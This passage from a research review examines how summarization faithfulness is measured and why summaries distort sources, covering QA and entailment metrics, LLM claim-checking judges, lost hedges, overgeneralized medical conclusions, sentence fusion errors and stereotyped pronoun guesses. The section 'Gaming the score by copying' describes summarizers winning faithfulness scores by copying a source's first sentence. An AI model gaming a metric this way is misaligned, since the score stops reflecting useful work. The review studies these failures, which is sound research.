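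Maynez and colleagues offered three explanations. Their question generator had learned from human-written text but was applied to summarizer output. It tended to include a summary's hallucinations in its questions, as with the coal mine. They also argued that, for extreme summaries, matching answers do not reliably indicate faithfulness.

The number of questions may also have contributed. Their method produced 3,704 questions for 2,500 summaries, or about 1.5 each. In tests by Wang and colleagues on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the correlation between QAGS and human judgments rose from 0.42 with five questions to 0.55 with 20. But on XSum it rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, so a shortage of questions can't be the full explanation.

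Durmus and colleagues soon reported the opposite result. They collected their own judgments of 286 XSum sentences, and these judgments had a correlation of 0.26 with FEQA and −0.06 with entailment. Their entailment classifier used a 2017 design that predates BERT. This probably explains much of the reversal, because Laban and colleagues found that another pre-BERT design was also far worse at checking summaries.

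Before testing QAGS on XSum, Wang and colleagues added the journalist's sentence back to the article, for both the human judges and QAGS, because facts that appear only in that sentence made errors hard to identify. Even with this change, the correlation between QAGS scores and human judgments was 0.17 on XSum, compared with 0.55 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. The human judges also agreed less with one another on XSum, which limits how closely any check can match their judgments.

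### Better questions, better comparisons

Fabbri and colleagues tested which steps of the question-answering approach mattered by swapping one component at a time. They measured balanced accuracy on held-out data from the six datasets Laban and colleagues used, with some labels revised. Their best combination, QAFactEval, scored 77.5%.

Question generation mattered more than question answering. Using a weaker question generator lowered the score to 67.0%, while none of the other question-answering models tested lowered it by more than two points. Generating questions only about names, dates and similar items, rather than about all noun phrases, lowered the score to 66.4%, because the average summary had only three such items. QAFactEval also replaced word-overlap F1 with a model trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which scored about six points higher.

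QAFactEval also tries to answer each question from the summary it came from, and drops the question if it can't. It then gives a score of zero to any question that the source can't answer. Without this second check, the question-answering model would have to return its best guess. If the summary had put a real name from the article in the wrong role, that guess could be the same wrong name, and the error would count as a match.

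The zero rule can also penalize faithful statements. In one example, a summary correctly states that "The band will perform two shows". The source is about the band Twisted Sister, but the model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so the statement scored 0. If the model had been forced to answer, it would have returned "Twisted Sister", and the statement would have scored 0.80.

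Fabbri and colleagues compared many checks using the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

| Human judgments | Entailment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, XSum | 0.431 (whole article) | 0.044 |
| Durmus and colleagues, XSum | −0.056 (older classifier) | 0.263 (FEQA) |
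| The judgments by Maynez and colleagues, retested by Fabbri and colleagues | 0.18 (sentence pairs) | 0.45 (QuestEval), 0.29 (QAFactEval) |

On the XSum summaries that Wang and colleagues collected, the newer question-answering metric QAFactEval scored 0.44, compared with 0.17 for the original QAGS. Sentence-pair entailment fell well behind the newer metrics on the same judgments. The weak result for question answering in 2020 therefore mostly reflects how QAGS was set up, not the approach as a whole.

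The drop for entailment, from 0.431 to 0.18, may come from splitting the article into sentences, which helps on longer summaries but does not suit a one-sentence summary that draws on several parts of an article. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different classifiers and correlation measures.

Classifying summaries as faithful or unfaithful remained hard. On XSumFaith, QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 63.1% and QuestEval 61.9%, about the same as entailment over sentence pairs at 61.5%. The best score, 68.8%, came from a version of BERTScore that compares the summary with the article rather than the reference and averages the scores of the three closest source sentences. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that BERTScore's word-by-word comparison suits the dataset's word-by-word annotations. Averaging over three sentences may also suit summaries that combine several source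 sentences.

### Gaming the score by copying

A system can score high on any of these checks without writing a useful summary. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a program that copies the first sentence of every article would get a nearly perfect score. That score would be correct, because the copied sentence is faithful. But when developers use the score as a goal, it rewards copying and does not penalize a summary that misses the point. The asthma trial's second sentence, about the smokers, would also get a top score on its own.

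Question answering has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues note that a summary identical to its source would get a perfect score. *QuestEval* (2021) partly addresses this by generating questions from both the summary and the source and answering each set from the other text. A summary that only copied the source's first sentence would leave many of the questions generated from the source unanswered. Fabbri and colleagues object that this approach mixes faithfulness with coverage of the important points.

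Maynez and colleagues recommended pairing entailment with a reference-based measure such as ROUGE, but ROUGE exposes copying only when the reference writers avoided it. In a small test on 50 articles from each dataset, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, ran a version of BART that takes 97% of its words from the source. On XSum, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.20, compared with 0.48 for Pegasus, which paraphrased more. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the references themselves copy heavily from the source, BART scored 0.39 and Pegasus 0.20.

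### Splitting a summary into claims

The most common approach today combines ideas from both families. A large language model splits the summary into claims and then judges whether the source supports each one. *HalluScan* (2026) writes the score as a simple fraction:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a summary of the asthma trial reads "In a twelve-week trial of 212 adults, the drug cut night-time attacks by 18%, including among smokers". A judge would check four claims: the length of the trial, the number of adults, the size of the effect and the benefit for smokers. The source supports the first three but not the last, so the score is 3/4. The judge can use the whole source for each claim, so combining several facts in one sentence is no longer a problem. The coal mine's collapse also can't go unchecked as an assumption, because "a coal mine collapsed" would be a separate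 claim.

According to *CHI* (2026), the idea took hold with FActScore, which split biographies into small facts and checked each against Wikipedia. To reduce costs, a later system, MiniCheck, trained smaller models to check facts nearly as well as GPT-4. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in several studies, large-model judges agreed most closely with human judgments, and that splitting text into claims improved agreement further. It also cites work in which such judges did worse on summaries of whole books.

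The verdict depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The judge in *HalluScan* checks each claim against the source "and general knowledge", so it could accept a claim that is true but missing from the source, which is an error under the strict definition of faithfulness. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses more precise instructions. A summary may omit peripheral details but may not weaken a claim, so it has to keep the source's level of certainty.

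*CHI* also criticizes reducing everything to one number. A summary with three wrong names gets the same score as one with three wrong figures, although the errors may need different fixes. A fraction can also be gamed, because a summary that makes one safe claim gets a perfect score. Copying the first sentence works for much the same reason.

Judges also make mistakes on individual sentences. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several models' labels with a human annotator's labels for 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%.

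### How accurate current checkers are

Recent papers tend to test checkers on AggreFact rather than on XSumFaith alone. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Source Ablation for Faithful Summarization*, describe it as a collection of summaries with yes/no faithfulness labels from earlier studies, including the one by Maynez and colleagues. The part they used covers newer summarizers and has separate sets for XSum and for CNN and Daily Mail. A larger benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines these two sets with nine others. Comparing a checker's results on the two sets gives a rough idea of how well it handles one-sentence summaries and longer ones.

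Older checks usually did worse on shorter summaries. Cao and colleagues measured how often a check scores a faithful summary above an unfaithful one, where 50% is chance. QuestEval scored 71.5% on the CNN set and 61.6% on XSum, which has shorter summaries, while SummaC scored about 66% on both.

For large models, the pattern has mostly reversed. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested 11 models with no examples in the prompt. Eight scored higher on XSum than on CNN, two scored lower and one scored the same. *HalluGuard* (2025) found that Qwen3-32B scored seven points higher on XSum, and *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports a gap of about four points in the same direction for a MiniCheck model with only 0.8 billion parameters.

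*GauntletScore* (2026) compares an engine that runs several checks with two models, called Readers A and B, that read each whole claim once. In both AggreFact sets, a "claim" is a whole summary, however many statements it contains.

| Checker | Reported in | XSum | CNN and Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 0.8 billion parameters | *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport* | 74.3 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | *HalluGuard* | 76.3 | 69.1 |
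| GPT-4o | *Verifying the Verifiers* | 80.2 | 71.4 |
| o3-mini | *Verifying the Verifiers* | 83.3 | 76.7 |
| o1 | *Verifying the Verifiers* | 81.2 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | *Verifying the Verifiers* | 75.6 | 77.7 |
| Reader A | *GauntletScore* | 75.8 | 67.1 |
| Reader B | *GauntletScore* | 73.6 | 65.8 |
| Engine with several checks | *GauntletScore* | 75.0 | 76.5 |

The papers may have sampled and scored the summaries differently, so the gap within each row means more than the differences between rows.

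The *GauntletScore* results suggest one reason for the reversal. Running several checks instead of one reading improved accuracy by 9 to 11 points on the CNN set but made almost no difference on XSum, where summaries are one sentence long and leave little to check separately. In a longer summary, a single reading can miss one unsupported claim among several supported ones. If a judge gets 10% of sentences wrong and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake on about 41% of five-sentence summaries. But *GauntletScore* reports that the gain was largest on the longest documents, so the length of the source may matter as much as the length of the summary. The extra checks also led the engine to reject some claims that the source supported.

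The CNN figures are also noisy. According to *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport*, 89.8% of the 558 summaries in the CNN test set are faithful, so about 57 are not. Because balanced accuracy gives the unfaithful group half the weight, catching five more of them raises the score by more than four points. A gap of two or three points between judges on this set could easily be due to chance.

Averages over many datasets can be just as misleading. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared a dedicated checker, Jev, with a frontier language model, Astra, on LLM-AggreFact. Their scores differed on all 11 datasets, sometimes by more than 14 points, but the differences mostly cancelled out, leaving the overall scores only 0.6 points apart. Each dataset had only about 45 claims, so the paper warns against quoting the result for any single dataset.

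Checkers do much worse on *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) because it contains only hard cases. The paper collected summaries from ten language models and kept those on which five popular checkers disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled the summaries, and the final dataset has 660 summaries of 66 passages. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. GPT-4o reached 56%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than guessing, at 45%.

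The five checkers used in the selection were partly bound to score low, because they could not all be right when they disagreed. But MiniCheck was not used in the selection, and its best version reached only 55%. These results are a poor guide to how checkers perform on an average summary, and they cover models from 2024. Part of the difficulty is the task itself. When the FaithBench annotators first worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it improved only after they discussed their disagreements.

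## How shortening a sentence can change its claim

The systems trained on BBC references learned to add names and dates that their articles lacked. A word limit can cause errors even when a summarizer adds no outside facts. To save words, the summarizer can delete part of a sentence or merge two sentences. It can also give a definite answer to a question the source leaves open, because the definite answer is usually shorter.

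### Which deletions are safe

When a sentence joins two facts with "and", a summarizer can usually drop one and keep a true statement. For example, "the drug is cheap and safe" implies "the drug is cheap". Dropping a restriction is riskier. Natural logic, the study of which inferences ordinary sentences allow, explains when the shorter sentence doesn't follow from the original.

Deleting a restriction, such as "heavy" in "heavy smokers", widens the group a sentence describes. This is safe after "some", since if some heavy smokers improved, then some smokers improved. But "no heavy smokers improved" does not imply "no smokers improved", because every light smoker may have improved. Logicians call a position upward entailing if widening the phrase there keeps the sentence true, and downward entailing if only narrowing does.

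In a sentence with "every", whether a modifier can be dropped without making a true claim false can depend on where it appears. "Every participant was a heavy smoker" implies "every participant was a smoker", but "every heavy smoker improved" does not imply "every smoker improved". With "most", either widening or narrowing the group can make a true claim false.

Some expressions do not narrow a group, and deleting them is unsafe in almost any sentence. A possible fracture may not be a fracture. "Police said the man had fled" does not imply that he had, and "the drug may help" does not imply that it does. Deleting "not" usually reverses the claim.

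### The asthma trial, one deletion at a time

The table applies these rules to the two-sentence asthma source. Each row starts from the full text and makes one cut.

| Deletion | What remains | Does it follow from the source? |
|---|---|---|
| The second sentence | The first sentence, unchanged | Yes |
| "twelve-week" | In a trial of 212 adults with mild asthma, … | Yes |
| "mild" | In a twelve-week trial of 212 adults with asthma, … | Yes |
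| "by 18%" | … the drug cut night-time attacks compared with placebo. | Yes |
| "compared with placebo" | … the drug cut night-time attacks by 18%. | No |
| "night-time" | … the drug cut attacks by 18% compared with placebo. | No |
| "41" | It did not help the participants who smoked. | Yes |
| "41" and "who smoked" | It did not help the participants. | No |
| "not" | It did help the 41 participants who smoked. | No |

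Dropping "night-time" from "cut night-time attacks" changes the claim, because "cut" works much like a negation. Daytime attacks may have risen, so a fall in night-time attacks does not show a fall in attacks overall. Verbs such as "prevent" and "ban" have the same effect.

If a summary shortens "reduced monthly attacks by 18% compared with placebo" to "reduced monthly attacks by 18%", a reader will probably take the 18% as a fall from the start of the trial. But if both groups started at ten attacks a month and the placebo group fell to eight, a treated group that ended 18% lower than the placebo group would have about 6.6 attacks a month, 34% below where it started.

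The "yes" rows can still mislead. "Adults with asthma" is accurate, but a reader may assume that some of them had severe asthma. Dropping the second sentence leaves a correct average, so the summary would still pass an entailment check, but it hides a large difference between smokers and non-smokers. If smokers had as many attacks as everyone else and the drug did nothing for them, attacks among the 171 non-smokers must have fallen by about 22% to produce the overall figure of 18%.

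*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a scale that can register this kind of omission, scoring claims from 1 to 5 by how much repair they need. A 1 needs no repair, and a 2 needs only a minor addition. A 3 lacks an important condition or exception, so it is broader or more certain than the evidence allows, though its main point survives. A 4 needs to be recast, and a 5 needs to be replaced. The asthma summary that leaves out smokers would probably get a 2 or a 3, depending on whether the scorer considers the exception important, as a doctor with many patients who smoke surely would. The scale catches more than an entailment test does, but it relies more on the scorer's judgment.

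### Lost hedges

Models also weaken hedges when they have no word limit to meet. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models paraphrase and simplify texts repeatedly. The certainty of the claims drifted, but scores for similarity in meaning to the source stayed high, so these scores are a poor way to detect a lost "may". The paper also counted hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "appear" in the sources. Chest X-ray reports had 4.84 per 100 words, about three times as many as a collection of texts on scientific findings, so they had more hedges to lose.

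Shortening does not affect all hedges equally. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with compressed summaries, which had fewer conversational hedges but a somewhat higher rate of formal ones. The fall was larger than the rise, so the paper attributes the change mainly to the loss of conversational uncertainty. Such a summary can look careful even though it leaves out much of the speaker's hesitation.

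A research abstract is already a short summary, so it has lost some of the paper's hedges before a model reads it. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The difference appeared only in some fields, and the test covered one model and a few journals from one publisher.

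### Broader conclusions in science summaries

The largest study of lost restrictions is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Two experts coded whether each text's conclusions were restricted or broad. A conclusion counted as broad if it did any of the following:

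- It made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such statements generics.
- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

Summaries were compared with the original texts and were at fault only if they made broader claims. In one case, the source concluded that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. Its summary left out the weekly dose, the 26 weeks, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added a claim about safety that the original conclusion had not made.

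Most of the tests of newer models used 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a broad conclusion when models were asked simply for a summary, asked to work step by step, or asked to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
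| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. They subtracted the 20% of abstracts that were already broad from the share of summaries that were broad, which was 46% for DeepSeek and 93% for Llama. In this net difference, a summary that narrows its source cancels one that widens it. Counting only the summaries that widened a restricted source gives a similar range, 29% to 73%.

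Asking for accuracy increased the share of broad summaries from every model in the table except Claude. Across the models, Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 1.90 for the accuracy request against the plain one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. ChatGPT-4o's share rose from 65% to 80%, which raised the odds from 1.9 to 4, so an odds ratio near 2 does not mean twice as many broad summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may backfire, as telling a person not to think of something does, but they did not test this.

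They also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts wrote for other experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. A university press office might do worse than *Journal Watch*, so the comparison probably favors human writers.

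These numbers are partly due to strict coding. DeepSeek was counted as overgeneralizing when it wrote that bariatric surgery "is associated" with less cancer, where the source said "was associated." Under every instruction, the four older models produced exactly as many newly broad summaries as summaries that moved from past to present tense. Models tend to write summaries in the present tense, and a reader who sees no harm in that would find the problem much smaller, though the dulaglutide summary is misleading in any tense.

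Peters and Chin-Yee varied the model, the instruction and the temperature, and repeated some tests. At temperature 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. The study shows that models drop restrictions when they summarize, but because it did not vary summary length, it does not show whether a tighter limit makes them drop more. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a cause unrelated to length: journals underreport null findings, and models that learn from the published literature may not correct for this when they summarize it.

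### Merging sentences

*Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between compressing one sentence and fusing two or more. It describes compression as easier because a system can remove unimportant clauses and keep the sentence true. The asthma example shows that whether the sentence stays true depends on which clause is removed. Fusion adds another risk, because the writer must also work out how the facts in different sentences relate.

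Researchers tested five summarization systems on CNN and Daily Mail articles. A program matched each summary sentence to the article sentences it most resembled, and classed the summary sentence as a fusion if it drew on two. Crowd workers then judged 500 fused sentences from the systems and 100 sentences from human-written summaries against the full articles. On average across the systems, weighted equally, 38.3% of fused sentences were unfaithful, compared with 11.6% of the human-written sentences. Weighting by the number of fused sentences raises the figure to about 43%, because the systems that fused most often also had higher error rates when fusing.

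Faithfulness depended heavily on how the system fused two sentences. When it joined stretches of similar length, one from each source sentence, 83% of the results were faithful, compared with 69% when the stretches were unequal. The figure fell to 53% when the system replaced a name, pronoun or description in one sentence with a different one from the other, and to 25% for more complicated mergers. The workers who judged the results did not agree very well, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

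*Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2020) includes two summarizer outputs that attribute an action to the wrong person. One article reported that Robert Downey Jr. had walked out of an interview, and that the journalist had begun asking about his political beliefs. In the summary, Downey asked the questions. In the other article, police accused the actress Kim Richards of kicking an officer after she had refused to leave. The summary described her kicking an officer "who refused to leave".

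To avoid such errors, a system has to recognize which phrases in the two sentences refer to the same person, thing or event. The 2020 study calls these links points of correspondence. Annotators marked them in 1,599 pairs of sentences, and only 38% of the linked phrases had any word in common. "Johnny Kemp" in one sentence might be "the singer" in the other. The best of three programs for finding such references scored only 35 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and false links, and none found more than about 3% of the links between events.

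Pointing out the links did not solve the problem, however. In *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (Lebanoff, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2020), judges accepted 71.7% of fusions from an ordinary Transformer and 70.9% from a version designed to tie linked phrases together. In one failure, the ordinary model fused sentences about Israel and the United States opposing the Palestinians' efforts to join the International Criminal Court into a claim that the two countries were investigating possible war crimes.

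Judges accepted 67.2% of the human-written fusions in that study, compared with 88.4% in 2019, probably because the later judges compared each fusion with just two article sentences. A detail that the writer took from elsewhere in the article would have seemed invented.

None of these studies varied the length. In the last one, pairs of source sentences averaged 52 tokens and outputs about 15, so the models cut roughly 70%. All the systems are from 2020 or earlier, and current models very likely fuse sentences better, but the need for fusion has not changed. Human writers fused sentences in 32% of their CNN and Daily Mail summary sentences, even though those summaries run to several sentences. A writer summarizing a whole article in one sentence must fuse more or leave more out.

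### Answering what the source leaves open

The message "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she was running late" is ambiguous about who was late. Keeping that ambiguity in a summary takes five words ("Surgeon or nurse running late"), while guessing takes only three ("Nurse running late"). A short limit therefore favours guessing, and a language model will tend to guess whatever was most common in its training text.

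AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested how often Apple Intelligence resolves an ambiguous pronoun when it shortens a text. Apple Intelligence summarizes notifications and messages on Apple devices with a model of about three billion parameters. The nonprofit wrote more than 70,000 short workplace texts, each with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. In 77% of the summaries, the model attached the pronoun to one profession. Of those choices, 67% followed gender stereotypes, which is about half of all the texts. All of the choices were unfaithful, including those that didn't follow stereotypes, because the source didn't establish which person the pronoun meant.

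The second test used 900 ambiguous texts about characteristics such as age, religion, disability and nationality. The model invented an association in 15% of cases, and 72% of these matched a stereotype. In an example from The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, but did not specify which had tested positive. The summary attributed the positive result to the gay client.

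These rates do not measure how many real notifications are wrong. AppleInsider quotes the report's caveat that the texts are "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions, not naturalistic notifications". Most real messages are less ambiguous. The task also doesn't make the invented associations inevitable. Google's Gemma3-1B, a third of the size, invented them in 6% of the same social scenarios.

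AI Forensics' overview does not compare summaries of different lengths. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, found that models overlooked the ambiguity in test sentences 95% of the time but recognized it when the researchers pointed it out. Models therefore guess at one meaning even when they are not asked for a summary, though a word limit makes it harder to state both possibilities.

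AI Forensics also had the model summarize 200 invented news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the main character's ethnicity. The summaries mentioned the ethnicity of 53% of white characters, 64% of Black characters, 86% of Hispanic characters and 89% of Asian characters. A summary that leaves out a person's ethnicity is still faithful, so the bias can be detected only by comparing many summaries.

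### Accurate summaries that change a decision

*When Summaries Distort Decisions*, the 2026 study of financial documents, measured how omissions would affect a reader's decisions. Language models compressed 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls, all from S&P 100 companies, into exactly 20 bullet points each. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries were about 4% of the original length. Its compression ratio for the filings was about 24, close to that of the Newsroom summaries.

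Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as investors. They read either the full document or the summary and gave probabilities that the share price would fall by more than 5% in the next quarter, rise by more than 5%, or do neither. The study averaged the probabilities from three readings of each text. A decision "flipped" if the most probable outcome differed between the summary and the full document.

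Some flips are noise, so the study also had the models read the full document a second time. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped.

| What the decision model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| A summary from a plain instruction | 31.5 | 24.9 |
| A summary from an instruction to keep comparisons and caveats | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| The better supported of two such summaries | 19.5 | 19.9 |

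To find out what the summaries had left out, the researchers split the filings into single facts and labelled each one as a headline result, context that affects how to read a result, or boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. They then added missing facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. Adding context restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or random facts. The difference was smaller for the earnings calls, where context restored the decision in 33% of cases and the other facts did so in 19% to 27%.

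In a Lockheed Martin earnings call, management described the Golden Dome missile defence programme as an opportunity that it could not yet quantify. One model's summary of the call listed the programme among the main new sources of growth and omitted a warning about older programmes. The summary led Gemini to predict a rise, although its forecast from the full transcript had been neutral.

The plain instruction probably made the problem worse. It required each bullet to contain exactly one fact, so including both a result and its caveat used two of the 20 bullets. The improved instruction let a bullet include the comparison needed to interpret a number. But it also told the summarizer that another model would use the bullets to make an investment judgment, and asked it to preserve the direction of that judgment. Some of the gain may come from this hint. The decision-makers were also models,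 whereas human analysts might notice a missing caveat or ask for the full filing.

Unlike the studies of fusion and overgeneralization, this one also varied the length of the summaries. GPT-5.4 mini wrote summaries of 5 to 40 bullets for 150 of the documents, and Gemini alone made the decisions. With longer summaries, Gemini's probabilities were closer to those it gave after reading the source, and most of the improvement came between 20 and 40 bullets. Even at 40 bullets, its decisions flipped far more often than when it read the full document a second time.

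## Whether length or rewording drives the errors

In the study of financial documents, longer summaries led to decisions closer to those based on the full text, probably because they left less out. Longer summaries may not be more faithful, though. Each extra claim is another chance for error, so a longer summary can contain more mistakes even if each claim is just as likely to be correct. Shorter summaries also tend to need more new wording. A high error rate in one-sentence summaries could therefore come from their length, the rewording, or the way researchers count errors.

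### Errors per summary and errors per claim

If each claim in a summary is wrong with probability p, and errors are independent, a summary with n claims has no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 5%. Its last column gives the error rate per claim at which a summary of each size would be error-free as often as the 12-claim summary is at 5%.

| Claims in the summary | Probability of no errors | Break-even error rate per claim |
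|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 46% |
| 3 | 86% | 19% |
| 6 | 74% | 10% |
| 12 | 54% | 5% |

A one-claim summary would have to be wrong more than 46% of the time to do worse than the 12-claim one.

Errors per summary can therefore rise while errors per claim fall. Suppose a summarizer gets 10% of its claims wrong in three-claim summaries and 5% wrong in 12-claim summaries. About 27% of the short summaries contain an error, compared with 46% of the long ones. The short summaries would do better in a study that counts faulty summaries and worse in one that measures the error rate per claim, and both results would be correct.

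The better count depends on how the summaries are used. An editor who sends out single headlines needs to know how many of them are wrong. An analyst who needs 12 facts about a company should care more about the rate per claim. In the example above, four short summaries would get all 12 facts right 28% of the time, compared with 54% for one long summary.

Errors in real summaries are not independent. A summarizer that confuses two people may repeat the mistake in every sentence about them. If errors always occurred together, so that each summary was either entirely right or entirely wrong, 95% of summaries would be error-free at any length. If they cluster only partly, between 54% and 95% of 12-claim summaries would be error-free.

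This arithmetic makes the XSum results look worse. Annotators found hallucinations in 73% of BertS2S's one-sentence summaries. If each summary makes three independent claims, the error rate is about 35% per claim.

### Experiments that vary the length

Janakiraman and Ghoraani (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization*, asked 17 language models for summaries of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, or roughly 40 to 110 words. They used 30 documents from each of seven collections, including news stories, patents, medical papers and chat messages. They measured faithfulness with SummaCConv, the version of SummaC with a small trained layer, and had another language model rate the overall quality of some summaries from 1 to 5.

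| Summary length | SummaCConv | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.486 | 4.28 |
| 100 tokens | 0.290 | 4.47 |
| 150 tokens | 0.281 | 4.51 |

Janakiraman and Ghoraani conclude that longer summaries are more likely to contain hallucinations, and recommend 50 tokens when accuracy matters most. SummaCConv averages over a summary's sentences, so extra sentences alone would not lower the score. In that respect, the drop in score for longer summaries is better evidence than a count of faulty summaries.

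But almost all of the drop comes between 50 and 100 tokens, and the next 50 tokens make hardly any difference. If errors built up as a summary went on, the score should keep falling. The shortest summaries may instead stay closer to single source sentences, such as the opening of a news story, and SummaC scores such summaries highly.

The metric also seems to respond to things other than faithfulness. Patents averaged 0.093 and chat messages 0.531, a much larger gap than the one between lengths, possibly because SummaC's classifier performs poorly on technical language. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.68, while the next best model averaged 0.35. A difference that large between capable models is more likely to reflect style or copying than DeepSeek-V3 being twice as accurate.

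The error rate may also vary with position in a long summary. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The short summaries had 100 to 200 words, and the long ones could be up to 30% as long as the source. They split each summary into small facts, scored each fact the way SummaC scores a sentence, and averaged the scores within each fifth of the summary.

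| Model and source length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

For three of the four models, all but Mistral, the last part of a summary was usually the least faithful. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to summarize sources of about 6,000 tokens in 50, 200 or 800 words, faithfulness fell towards the end of the 800-word summaries.

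Yang and colleagues suspect that long summaries weaken toward the end because the model comes to rely on its own earlier sentences more than on the source. Attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of the preceding text, shifted this way in Llama but not in Mistral. Summarizing the document in sections and then merging the results cut the gap between the last fifth and the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0. Yang and colleagues also checked whether the end of any summary would be weaker because writers put the best-supported material first. Scores for human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles dipped in the middle but recovered at the end.

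These results favour shorter summaries, because a summary that stops early avoids the worst part. But the overall error rate did not rise with length. GPT-4 checked Llama's long summaries sentence by sentence and judged 83% of sentences faithful for 1,000-token sources and 87% for 8,000-token sources, with no clear trend in between. The summaries grew with the sources, up to about 45 sentences. If each sentence has an 87% chance of being faithful and errors are independent, a 45-sentence summary would be error-free about once in 500 times, even though its sentences are as reliable as those in a much shorter summary.

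### When an adjustment for length reverses the result

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied systems that answer a question from retrieved passages. As in summarization, a faithful answer must contain only what the source text supports. In one experiment, they asked the same 50 questions with three instructions that differed only in their guidance on length, keeping the passages and model the same. GPT-5.1 then split the answers into claims and scored the share that the passages supported.

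| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Share of claims supported | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Detailed, with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

The one-sentence answers were more faithful than the detailed ones before the adjustment and less faithful after it. Levy and colleagues conclude that the one-sentence answers did better only because they had fewer claims to check.

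That conclusion is doubtful. Short answers make fewer claims, which would favour them in a count of answers with any error, but their score is already a share of claims, so making fewer does not raise it on average. The reversal comes from the adjustment, which fits a line relating faithfulness to the logarithm of length and measures how far each answer falls above or below it. The table implies that the line predicts about 0.89 for the one-sentence answers and 0.60 for the detailed ones. The detailed answers scored 0.64, better than their length predicted, while the short answers scored worse than theirs predicted.

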